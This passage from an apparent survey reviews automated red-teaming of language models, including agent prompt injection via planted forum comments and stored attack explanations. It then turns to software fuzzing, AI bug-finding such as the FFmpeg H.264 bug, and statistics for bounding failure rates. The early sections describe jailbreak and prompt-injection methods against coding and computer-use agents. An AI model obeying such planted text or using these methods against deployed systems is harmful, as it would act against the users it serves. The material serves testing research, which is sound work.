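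Choosing methods at random gave 12%. A single jailbreak prompt by a human expert, used unchanged on every request, reached 37% on the same model, so random combinations must often have spoiled methods that worked by themselves. The best fixed combination in the record reached 83% on Llama 3.1, about the same as the whole system. Zhou and colleagues picked this combination after seeing the results, which somewhat inflates its score. The result still suggests that most of the useful knowledge for this target could be a single fact about which two methods work well together.

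They also tested *Rainbow Teaming*, which succeeded on 18% of requests to Llama 3.1 and none to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AutoRedTeamer* succeeded on 28% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Rainbow Teaming* builds an archive of varied prompts, which puts it at a disadvantage when the test is a fixed list of requests. All of these target models are now old.

*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that tries to learn from its failures, whereas *AutoRedTeamer* mostly records what worked. The attacker plants a comment in an online forum that an AI agent reads while doing a task on a computer. It starts with 11 hand-written principles for writing these comments. After a failure, a language model examines what the agent did, guesses why the attack failed and writes a new principle, which the attacker can then use on every task. An attack counts as a success only if the agent both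 takes the harmful action and completes the user's task, which a program checks by inspecting the computer.

The first three columns of results come from 50 tasks. The fixed text is the same for every task, and the other two versions had up to ten attempts per task. The last two columns come from 50 new tasks, with one attempt each and no further learning:

| Target | Fixed text | Hand-written principles | With learned principles | New tasks, hand-written | New tasks, with learned |
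|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% | 12% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% | 6% | 26% |

On the original tasks, the learned principles added 14 to 20 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from task-specific feedback, because a lesson from the first attempt at a task was available for the second. On new tasks, where no such feedback was available, the gains were still 8 to 20 points. With 50 tasks per target, the smallest gain is only four extra successes.

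The lessons also carried over between models. Xiong and colleagues took two principles learned from Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them, one at a time, to attackers facing Gemini and Opus 4.8. On Gemini, the success rate rose from 8% to 18% with one principle and to 12% with the other. On Opus 4.8, it rose from 10% to 16% and 14%. A tester with little access to a target could therefore learn some of what is needed from a different model.

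Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, stored explanations instead of attacks or advice. Each one states why an attack works, what condition makes it possible and what evidence would refute it. For example, a coding agent may judge every edit separately and fail to notice that a series of harmless edits removes a security check. The system has to write down the explanation before it designs an attack to test it, so it cannot invent a reason afterwards. It keeps an explanation only after at least three confirmations, including one successful attack, and only if

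$$\frac{\text{confirmations}+1}{\text{conclusive tests}+2} \ge 0.6$$

Three confirmations in four tests are enough, but three in five are not.

The researchers tested the stored explanations on new tasks with one attack per task, using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex with three Chinese models. Attacks using the explanations succeeded in 47.0% of cases, compared with 32.8% for the best of five earlier methods, which store items such as successful prompts, strategies or attack programs. On one of the three benchmarks, however, the benchmark's own fixed attacks did slightly better.

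The main ablations change how the system selects explanations but do not remove the store altogether. Removing the requirement to state what would refute an explanation lowered success on new tasks by 13.4 points on average. Keeping an explanation after its first success, without waiting for more confirmations, lowered success by about 4 points. In one setting, removing a reviewer that periodically audits the explanations hardly changed success during the search (74.0% compared with 72.5%) but lowered success on new tasks by 17.8 points. High success during a search is therefore a poor guide to how useful its lessons will be later.

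A more basic problem with the comparison to earlier methods is that the systems used different language models. Mao and colleagues ran theirs on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while most of the others generated their attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max. In a control experiment against one target, they ran their system on Qwen too and compared it with four of the earlier methods. Its lead over the best of them fell from 16 points to zero on one benchmark and from 7 to 1 on another, but only from 14 to 11 on the third. So on two of the three benchmarks, most or all of the advantage that had seemed to come from the stored explanations was due to the choice of language model.

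## Software fuzzing: generic fuzzers, format-aware fuzzers and language models

Programmers have been fuzzing software since the early 1990s, so the evidence on generic and informed search is much richer for software than for AI models. A fuzzer runs a program on a very large number of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Crashes are easy to identify, whereas judges can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. Researchers can also put old bugs back into a program and count how many each fuzzer finds.

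Simple fuzzers have a strong record. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) cites a 24-hour comparison on the same set of programs in which AFL, a popular fuzzer, found 68 bugs, while angr, a tool that calculates what input would lead down each path through the code, found 16. Google's OSS-Fuzz service now runs fuzzers continuously on widely used open-source projects.

### The coverage-guided loop

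AFL is a coverage-guided fuzzer. It first adds code to every point where the target program can branch, so that it can see which branches an input executes and roughly how often. It starts with some sample files, called seeds, and then

1. chooses a saved input;
2. trims it to the smallest size that still executes the same code;
3. makes many altered copies, for instance by flipping bits or joining two inputs together;
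4. runs the program on each copy;
5. saves any copy that executes a new branch, or an old branch a clearly different number of times, and discards the rest;
6. returns to step 1.

Coverage works much like a gradient because it rewards partial progress. A random file would almost never get far into an image decoder, but a file that gets slightly further than the others becomes the starting point for the next round.

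This guidance disappears when the program requires an exact value. *Magma* (2020), a benchmark made from real bugs, includes one in libpng, a library that reads PNG images. For an ordinary colour image, libpng multiplies the width by 3, adds 1 and later divides by the result. If the width is 1,431,655,765, the result is

$$3 \times 1{,}431{,}655{,}765 + 1 = 4{,}294{,}967{,}296 = 2^{32}$$

which is one more than the largest number that fits into 32 bits. The computer therefore stores zero, and the division fails. No other width does this, and a nearly correct width executes no new code, so the fuzzer has as little to go on as with the four-byte parser. Only three of the seven fuzzers in the experiment triggered the bug. The fastest was SymCC-AFL, which can solve equations taken from the program.

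Checksums cause similar trouble. Many file formats contain a number calculated from the rest of the file, so almost any random change creates a mismatch, and the program rejects the file.

Structured text is another obstacle. *Superion* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) explains that flipping bits in XML or JavaScript usually produces a syntax error, so AFL spends most of its time testing the parser and rarely reaches the code behind it. Trimming makes this worse. In one of the paper's examples, AFL cut pieces out of XML tags because the broken file still executed the same code.

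### What testers can add

Testers have several ways to give a fuzzer knowledge of the target:

| Addition | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Seed files | Examples to start from |
| Dictionary | Keywords and special values to insert |
| Grammar | Rules for building inputs that the parser accepts |
| Harness | A small program that passes each input to the part of the target worth testing |
| Bug detector | Checks that turn a silent error into a crash |

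The harness affects how soon fuzzers trigger a bug, even when it leads to the same faulty code. *Magma* includes a bug in an image library that fuzzers can reach through a general-purpose program or a harness designed for fuzzing. The fuzzers reached the faulty code quickly through both, but every fuzzer triggered the bug sooner through the harness.

The choice of seeds can greatly affect how many crashing inputs a fuzzer finds, and non-empty seeds don't always help. Klees and colleagues ran AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, on a tool that lists the symbols in a compiled program. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs when it started from an empty file, but only 24 when it started from a small set of non-empty files.

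Some improvements give generic fuzzers better feedback without any knowledge of the target. The fuzzer honggfuzz replaces the standard function for comparing strings with a version that reports how much of the string matched. It can then find a required keyword piece by piece instead of guessing it all at once, and the tester doesn't need to know the keyword. On a libpng bug that requires a particular label in the file, honggfuzz succeeded early in every run, while most of the AFL-based fuzzers did not.

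### Grammars against bit flips

Wang and colleagues built *Superion* by adding a grammar to AFL. Superion parses each saved input into a tree whose branches are statements and expressions. It then swaps branches within a file or between two files, which usually produces valid code. When it trims an input, it removes whole branches instead of arbitrary stretches of text.

They ran it for about three months on four programs and compared it with AFL:

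| Program | Input format | New bugs, *Superion* | New bugs, AFL | Lines executed, *Superion* | Lines executed, AFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| libplist | XML | 11 | 5 | 68.9% | 50.8% |
| WebKit | JavaScript | 13 | 0 | 78.0% | 56.0% |
| Jerryscript | JavaScript | 4 | 1 | 88.2% | 84.0% |
| ChakraCore | JavaScript | 3 | 0 | 76.9% | 54.5% |

AFL found no bugs that *Superion* missed. It found nearly half of the XML bugs but only one of the 20 JavaScript bugs, a character-encoding bug. The grammar probably helped more with JavaScript because JavaScript has a much stricter structure than XML.

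Supplying the knowledge took little work, because grammars for both languages were already public and the same JavaScript grammar worked for three different programs. Making one change to a tree took about 0.25 to 1.5 times as long as running the program on the result. By Böhme and Paul's reasoning, an informed test can take that much longer and still be worthwhile if the bugs are rare enough, and they evidently were.

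But a count of new bugs tends to favour a new tool. People had already fuzzed these programs heavily, so before the experiment began, developers had probably fixed many of the bugs that AFL could find. The same may be true of jsfunfuzz, an established JavaScript fuzzer that builds programs from hand-written rules. In three months it found only cases where WebKit and ChakraCore ran out of memory. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the rules, since nobody can write down everything the language allows. The bug counts also come without any measure of variation between runs. Earlier bug fixes affect the coverage figures less, because they don't prevent AFL from executing more code.

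### Compilers that give the wrong answer

A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run, and it can do this incorrectly without crashing. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a version of GCC, a widely used compiler, that mistranslated a comparison so that 1 came out as greater than 255. A fuzzer that only detects crashes would miss this bug.

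Csmith writes random C programs, translates each with several compilers and compares the results. If two compilers agree and a third does not, the third is probably wrong. This works only if the program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose effect is undefined and 52 for which a compiler may choose between several behaviours. A program that relies on any of them could give different results on two correct compilers. Most of the complexity in Csmith's 40,000 lines of code comes from avoiding these operations.

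In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. GCC's developers put 25 of the bugs in their most urgent category. Yang and colleagues did not run a generic fuzzer for comparison, but one that flips bits would have produced mostly invalid programs and could not have recognised a wrong translation. Knowledge of C helped in judging translations as much as in searching for bugs, because restricting the input programs made the comparison between compilers meaningful.

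Those restrictions also meant that Csmith could not test how compilers handle floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions, because it generated none of them. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020), in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*, used a generator that avoided undefined behaviour in a different way and followed different rules for varying its programs. They found more than 220 further bugs in GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler. Some may have been introduced after Csmith's tests, but the number suggests that Csmith had missed others despite its built-in knowledge of C.

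### How fuzzing experiments go wrong

Klees and colleagues examined 32 papers on new fuzzing methods and found problems in the experiments of every one. They then spent more than 50,000 hours of processor time comparing AFL with AFLFast. The result depended heavily on how they set up the comparison:

| Crashing inputs found | AFL | AFLFast |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol-listing tool, one run each | about 1,200 | about 800 |
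| Same tool, median of 30 runs | 400 | about 1,250 |
| Image converter, after 13 hours | 0 | nearly 40 |
| Image converter, after 24 hours | 39 | 52 |

A researcher who ran each fuzzer only once could have reported that AFL was 50% better. Nearly three fifths of the 32 papers seem to have compared single runs, and in 11 the runs lasted less than five or six hours. The choice of baseline and target programs also affects the result. AFLFast did better than AFL on a group of programming tools but had no significant advantage on the image programs, so testing only the programming tools would have overstated AFLFast's benefit.

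The number of crashes is also a poor measure of how many bugs a program has, even though each crash clearly shows a failure. AFL tries to count only distinct crashes by comparing the code that each input executed, but for one program it reported 57,142. Klees and colleagues applied all of the developers' later fixes, grouped the crashing inputs by the fix that stopped each crash, and found nine groups. A second common method, which compares the chain of function calls at the moment of the crash, still counted a typical bug dozens of times and sometimes merged different bugs into one. Prompt injection contests have the same problem when they count reworded attacks as new ones.

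Benchmarks with known bugs avoid this kind of miscounting, but the choice of bugs can determine which fuzzer does best. LAVA-M, a popular benchmark, contains 2,265 artificial bugs in four small programs. The bugs are all of one type, which favours fuzzers that can match exact values. In *Magma*'s tests, ten runs of AFL++, a successor to AFL, found 936 bugs on LAVA-M, while ten runs of AFL found five. *Magma*'s own benchmark contains 118 real bugs, and the two fuzzers performed about equally well on most of its programs. The LAVA-M results alone would therefore have greatly overstated how much matching exact values helps.

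*Magma* also distinguishes reaching a bug (executing the faulty line) from triggering it (executing that line under the conditions that cause the fault). In 24-hour runs, the seven fuzzers together reached 74 of the 118 bugs and triggered 43. No single fuzzer triggered more than 37. One bug in OpenSSL, an encryption library, took ten seconds to reach and up to 20 hours on average to trigger. In week-long runs, the fuzzer MOPT-AFL triggered 11 further bugs that honggfuzz, the fastest in the first 24 hours, never triggered.

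Fuzzers still reach bugs that they fail to trigger. Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Magma*, ran three fuzzers for 24 hours on an updated version of the benchmark with 127 bugs. The fuzzers reached 77 and triggered 43, so they ran the faulty code for the other 34 without setting off the fault. People had already found and reported all of these bugs, and undiscovered ones may be harder to trigger.

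### Language models that read the code

A language model can read a program's source code and reason about which input would break it. Google Project Zero (2024) describes Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google's security researchers developed with Google DeepMind. They gave the agent recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database program, and asked it to look for related problems that the developers had not fixed. The agent found a serious bug that had not yet appeared in an official release.

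SQLite numbers the columns of a table and uses −1 as a special value for the row's own identifier. One function treated −1 as an ordinary column number and wrote data outside the memory reserved for it. A single short query could trigger the bug. The agent found the bug by reading one code change, forming a vague suspicion about a related function and testing queries until one crashed the program.

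OSS-Fuzz had missed the bug because its harness left out the extension that contained the faulty function. Another harness contained an older version without the bug. The researchers then gave AFL a suitable harness and seeds containing the relevant keywords, but it still found nothing in 150 hours of processor time. Adding the keywords to its dictionary did not solve the problem. AFL seemed to need a seed very close to the crashing query, because that query executed much the same code as harmless ones.

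This does not show that a language model was necessary. The researchers acknowledge that AFL is badly suited to database queries, and in late 2024 they thought a fuzzer written specifically for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent. Models have since become far better at finding bugs.

### Fuzzers and models in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a contest for systems that find and repair bugs without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the 2025 final, in which seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real programs with planted bugs. Most systems combined fuzzers with language models, which wrote small Python programs to generate seeds, looked for suspicious code and tried to construct crashing inputs. The organisers supplied the harnesses, so the contest did not test whether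 a model can write a good one.

Zhang and colleagues also ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same 63 bugs, using the standard OSS-Fuzz set-up:

| Who found the bug | C programs | Java programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fuzzer | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Only the teams' systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The generic search found more than half of the bugs, though the organisers had made many of the C bugs easy to find because they wanted to test repairs. Zhang and colleagues also gave it an advantage that no real tester has by running it only on harnesses that led to a planted bug. Each harness had 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and a bug counted if any of three attempts found it. The teams' systems had to divide their resources among dozens of harnesses, most of which led to no planted bug.

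For 15 of the 22 bugs that only the teams found, the task included a list of recently changed lines, which narrowed the search considerably. The teams' language models used this list to construct inputs that random changes would almost never produce, such as a PDF containing a particular kind of form or text that becomes dangerous only after decoding. The models were probably the main reason for the teams' success, since one team added only language models to an ordinary fuzzer and still found several bugs that the fuzzer had missed. The two C bugs that nobody found required encryption or similar calculations, which the models kept getting wrong.

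ARPA-H, which ran the contest with DARPA, gives the teams' combined total as 54 bugs in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. If it counted the same 63 bugs, the teams missed only two that the ordinary fuzzer found. Individual teams missed many more, usually for mundane reasons. One project's harnesses filled the disk, and some systems stopped working partway through the contest. The usual bug detector could not detect one arithmetic error, and only one team's system handled it successfully. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

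DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the teams spent a total of $359,000, including $82,000 on language models, or about $152 per successful task, counting repairs and reports as well as bugs. The systems also found real bugs that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues count 25 of these.

### The FFmpeg bug

In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that an Anthropic model had found thousands of serious bugs in widely used software. Their procedure is nearly the same for every project:

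1. The model rates each source file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug.
2. Separate copies of the model each take one file, starting with the most promising. They read the code, form a theory and run the program to test it.
3. Another copy reviews each report and discards trivial ones.

The instructions contain almost no information about the target, but the model learns about it by reading. Step 1 resembles the "suspicion testing" that Hamlet and Taylor proposed in 1990, with the model supplying the suspicions.

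One of the bugs was in FFmpeg, which plays and converts video in most browsers and streaming services. People have fuzzed it for years. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, automated tools had executed the faulty line five million times without anyone noticing the bug.

The bug is in the code that decodes H.264, a common video format. It works like this:

1. H.264 divides each frame into one or more slices. FFmpeg numbers them from 0 and keeps a table of which slice each part of the frame belongs to.
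2. The table has room for numbers up to 65,535. FFmpeg fills it with 65,535 at the start, to mean "no slice yet".
3. The counter that numbers the slices has no such limit. If a frame contains 65,536 slices, the last one gets the number 65,535.
4. When FFmpeg decodes this slice, it checks whether the neighbouring part of the frame belongs to the same slice. At the edge of the frame there is no neighbour, but the table contains 65,535, so the numbers match.
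5. FFmpeg treats the missing neighbour as real, writes outside its memory and crashes.

An ordinary video has only a few slices per frame, so the check always gives the right answer. In *Magma*'s terms, the fuzzers had reached the bug but never triggered it.

The way coverage-guided fuzzers work suggests why more running time did not help. The first few videos already execute the faulty line, so executing it again earns no reward. AFL rewards an input that executes a branch more often, but it sorts the counts into a few groups, and the highest begins at 128, so going from 200 slices to 60,000 does not count as progress. AFL may also remove extra slices when it trims a saved video, because it keeps the shorter file if the coverage is the same.

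A grammar for H.264 would have produced more valid videos, but not necessarily one with 65,536 slices in a frame. The useful knowledge was that the table and the counter had different limits. This mismatch indicated which number to try, and it was visible in the code available to the model.

Knowing roughly where to look makes the search much cheaper. Carlini and colleagues spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg, which found an H.264 bug and others. After they published the details, a blogger at tosanjay looked for the same bug with a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from the compiled program instead of the source code. The model identified the bug for less than $12, though the blogger did not confirm it by running the program. The blogger already knew the bug's location and type, told the model to examine the H.264 code, and refined the tool's rules after a first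 attempt failed to connect the relevant facts.

Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of a thousand runs would succeed. The thousand runs cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

The model has also outperformed its predecessors on OSS-Fuzz projects. Given one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points, it caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and took full control of ten fully patched programs. Two earlier models caused the mildest kind in 150 to 175 cases and never took full control. Developers fix the bugs that OSS-Fuzz finds, so the remaining bugs are largely those that fuzzers miss, and these results do not show that reading code beats fuzzing in general. A fuzzer might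 have found most of the original bugs sooner and for less money. The two methods can also work together. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8E67XSC7 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026), a report on another bug credited to the model, describes a crash that three separate fuzzing runs reproduced.

False alarms were rare for memory errors, because a detector can confirm that a program has misused its memory. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by an earlier model, and all of them were real. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify. Severity is more a matter of opinion, but human experts agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports.

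### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

A search for harmful chatbot advice depends on a judge that can make mistakes, because harmful advice does not cause a crash. Software testing has the same difficulty with semantic bugs. *Magma* contains a libpng bug in which two ways of requesting the same information return different results. No standard detector catches it, because someone first has to specify that the results should match.

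Zhang and colleagues' study shows how often an automatic judge can be wrong in such cases. They gave two AI agents the crashing inputs and asked them to fix the bugs. A repair passed the automatic checks if the program compiled, no longer crashed on that input and passed its usual tests. Human reviewers rejected 20 of one agent's 53 passing repairs and 26 of the other's 57. Many of the rejected repairs stopped the crash without removing its cause, or changed the program's behavior in ways that the tests did not cover.

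Csmith's method of comparing several compilers is also hard to apply to chatbots. It works because correct compilers must agree on a program that has only one meaning, but safe chatbots can answer the same question quite differently.

Coverage has no agreed counterpart in a neural network. A program executes different lines for different inputs, but a typical image classifier performs the same calculations on every photograph, with different numbers. Researchers have proposed measuring coverage by which neurons become active, but it is disputed whether this measure is related to failures. Even in software, a faulty line can be executed millions of times without exposing the fault, as the FFmpeg bug shows.

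Grammars may also help less with chatbots than with compilers. A compiler rejects a program with a syntax error before most of the compiler's own code runs, but a chatbot replies to almost any text. Grammars are more likely to help with AI agents that read structured files or call other software, because a malformed input may never reach the model.

Distinct failures are also harder to count in chatbots than in ordinary software. Klees and colleagues could reduce 57,142 crashes to nine bugs because each fix changed a small part of the program and stopped a particular group of crashes. Retraining a chatbot changes its behaviour on many prompts at once, so there is no equally clean way to tell whether two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness.

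Finally, people and language models cannot read a network's parameters as they read source code. Testers can read the software around the model, such as a filter or the program that lets an agent send email. The description of MELON's mechanism helped Nasr and colleagues' search much as source code helps a search for bugs. For the model itself, testers have to rely on partial substitutes, such as the differences in internal activations that revealed what a model's extra training was about.

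## What an unsuccessful search allows a tester to claim

A tester who finds a jailbreak can show it to the developer, but a tester who finds nothing has to decide how much to claim. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1970, as Böhme (2018) recalls in *STADS*, that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. It can still show that failures are rare under certain conditions. The possible claims are listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

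| Claim | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| This search found no failure | A record of the search, and evidence that the search and the judge work |
| At most a stated share of uses fail | Independent random draws from those uses |
| The next use is unlikely to show a new kind of failure | The same, plus a rule for telling kinds apart |
| Failures will stay rare at a much larger scale | An assumption about how rare failures are distributed |
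| No input in a stated region fails | A proof, or a test of every input in the region |
| No input fails at all | The same for every possible input |

Even the weakest claim requires checking the search itself. An attack may fail only because the tester ran it badly, as AutoAttack's results showed for many published defences. A simple check is to run the same search on a target with known faults, such as an undefended model. If the search finds nothing there either, its failure on the real target is not evidence of safety.

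### How common failures could still be

Suppose a share *p* of inputs fails and the tester draws *n* inputs independently at random. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. The true rate may be far lower, but a rate of 0.03% would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To claim a rate below one in a billion, the tester would need about three billion tests without a failure.

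Some common statistical methods hide this uncertainty. The bootstrap, for example, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. If the data contain no successful attacks, neither do the new samples, so the method gives an interval from 0% to 0%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreaking attempts, points this out for one of its results, where an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 3.6%.

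The formula also requires independent tests. A tester who sends 100 requests 100 times each runs 10,000 tests, but whether a test fails may depend almost entirely on the request. If so, the tester has examined only 100 cases, and the upper limit on the share of bad requests is about 3%, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent tests would give.

A judge that misses failures raises the limit too. If it detects a share *r* of them, the limit becomes about 3/(*rn*). The classifier that Casper and colleagues trained on human labels detected only 44% of false statements. With such a judge, 10,000 tests without a reported failure would give a limit of 0.07% instead of 0.03%.

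The biggest restriction is that the limit applies only to inputs from the source the tester sampled. Suppose one prompt in a million breaks a chatbot. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would include none of these 99% of the time, and the tester could correctly report that failures are rare. But an attacker who has found one of these prompts can send it repeatedly and succeed every time.

A tester can apply the same formula to an attack, as long as each complete run counts as one test. If greedy coordinate gradient fails on all 100 randomly chosen requests, it probably succeeds on fewer than 3% of requests from the same source, given the same budget. The hundreds of thousands of queries within each run do not lower this limit, because each query depends on the results of earlier ones. The limit also does not apply to other attacks.

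### The chance of a new kind of failure

Once developers have fixed the failures they know about, they need to know how likely they are to meet a new kind. Ecologists face a similar problem when they have caught 2,000 insects and want to know whether the next one will belong to a new species. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out an estimate while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Böhme applied it to software testing:

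$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of trials and $f_1$ is the number of kinds of failure that appeared exactly once. If a red team runs 2,000 trials and 40 kinds of failure appear once each, the estimated chance that the next trial will show a new kind is 40/2,000, or 2%. This is because any of the 2,000 trials could have come last, and in 40 of those cases the last trial would have shown a kind of failure that no other trial had shown.

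Even before a fuzzer finds any bugs, testers can make this estimate by counting the different paths that inputs take through the program. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on the image library libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared once, which put the estimate below one in a million.

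AFL had found no crashes. In Böhme's scheme, a first crash would count as a new kind even if it happened on a familiar path, so the chance of a crash cannot exceed the chance of a new kind. This bound was his answer to Hamlet and Taylor, who had argued that a search without failures, however long it runs, gives no confidence that a program is correct.

If AFL's inputs were independent, the 3/*n* formula would give a limit about 30 times lower for crashes. But AFL builds on inputs that reached new code, so its chance of hitting a particular bug can rise during a run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, argue that this makes it impossible to estimate the risk of a crash directly. The chance of reaching new code is an excellent upper limit on that risk, but the usual estimators greatly underestimate it for fuzzers like AFL. An engineer who trusts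 them might stop a run that would need to be orders of magnitude longer to reach the desired level of safety.

This bias matters for red-teaming because many automated attackers also learn from their results. An attacker that has just discovered a promising trick may be about to find ten new failures, even when an estimate based on its earlier attempts suggests that few remain. A tester can avoid the bias by drawing a separate random sample after the search, but the resulting estimate applies to ordinary inputs, not to what the attacker might try next.

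Some researchers have suggested that the bias becomes negligible once the number of program elements that have appeared exactly once equals the number that have appeared exactly twice. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test this by comparing fuzzers with and without feedback, and by using artificial programs in which they know how much code is reachable. They note that the bias might grow again during a run.

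The estimate can also be too high. One run of a program usually executes many pieces of code, so if a tester counts each piece as a kind, a single run can add many kinds. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the 100th run enters a long, rarely visited part of a program. This raises the number of pieces seen only once from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate jumps to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. Three of the 100 runs do, so their estimate is 3%. In tests on real software, their estimator's median error was a fifth of the standard estimator's. A chatbot conversation with several failures causes the same problem, and counting conversations instead of failures would help there too.

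### Deciding what counts as a kind and when to stop

The estimate depends on how the tester sorts jailbreaks into kinds. If every difference in wording makes a new kind, nearly every kind appears only once, and the estimated chance of finding another new kind stays high. If all jailbreaks count as one kind, the estimate falls to zero once the tester has found two jailbreaks. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the method to machine learning systems, therefore treats the choice of categories as a key step. The categories have to capture differences that affect reliability, but finer categories leave fewer examples in each.

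Even with sensible categories, 2% is an estimate and not a guarantee. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a bound on the error that holds whatever the true distribution is. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the estimate differs from the true chance by no more than

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

For 2,000 trials and 95% confidence, the margin is 11 percentage points, so a tester cannot rule out a true chance of 13% from the bound alone. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 257,000 trials. The actual error is usually smaller, because the bound has to hold for the worst possible distribution.

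A tester who checks the estimate every day and stops when it looks low enough creates another problem, because the estimate may be low on that day by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a method that allows for repeated checks. It works like a gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some threshold. For a threshold of 10%, a simplified version goes like this:

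1. The gambler starts with one unit of money.
2. After a session without a new kind of failure, the money grows by a factor of 1.1.
3. After a session with a new kind, only a tenth of the money is left.
4. Testing stops when the gambler has at least 20 units.

If the true chance of a new kind is 10% or more, the gambler does not gain on average, so the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every session and still have 95% confidence. If no failures occur, testing stops after 32 sessions, close to the 30 given by the 3/*n* formula. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times so that a run of early failures does not delay stopping too much.

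The researchers tried the method on records of real sessions with coding agents, in which a judge model had identified failures that they then grouped into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of finding a new kind of failure was below 10%, because many kinds were rare and enough of them had to appear first. A version that used a cheap, imperfect judge and checked some of its labels needed only 896 reliable labels, but 8,943 sessions.

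The method also works when test tasks differ from real ones, provided the tester knows how much more or less common each task will be in real use. A company can often estimate this for ordinary customers, but not for an attacker who has yet to choose a prompt.

### What a bigger budget would find

A developer who has found no new bugs for a month might wonder whether an attacker with more computers would. Böhme and Falk (2020) studied this in *Fuzzing*, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug within a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines by some factor. If that factor is two, finding ten more bugs requires 1,024 times as many machines.

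The fuzzers were not run on more machines. Instead, the times at which they had found bugs or reached new code were divided by the number of machines, which assumes that machines lose no time coordinating. Real machines lose some, so the same results would take more computing than calculated.

We would expect this pattern if the remaining bugs differ enormously in rarity. Suppose a random input triggers one bug once in a thousand tries, another once in two thousand, another once in four thousand, and so on. Each time testers double the number of tests, they can expect to find roughly one more bug.

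This partly helps defenders. Böhme and Falk consider a company that finds five new critical bugs by using 100 times as many machines as before. After the company fixes them, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase in machines to find about five more. But this estimate applies only to an attacker who uses the same search. Fuzzers missed the FFmpeg bug for years, and a language model found it by reading the code.

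### Forecasts from small tests

Since nobody can test a model a billion times before release, some researchers try to predict from a small test what a larger one would find. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) makes such predictions for best-of-N, an attack that tries many altered copies of each request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of unaltered requests on the first attempt. The attack succeeded on 41% of requests when it tried 100 altered versions of each, and on 78% when it tried 10,000.

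Success rates on many models roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts *N*:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, and *a* and *b* are constants that the researchers fitted for each model. For example, a curve through the two results for Claude would predict a success rate of 88% after 100,000 attempts. To test such forecasts, Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate for up to 10,000. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average across text, images and audio. When the final success rate was high, they consistently underestimated it, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

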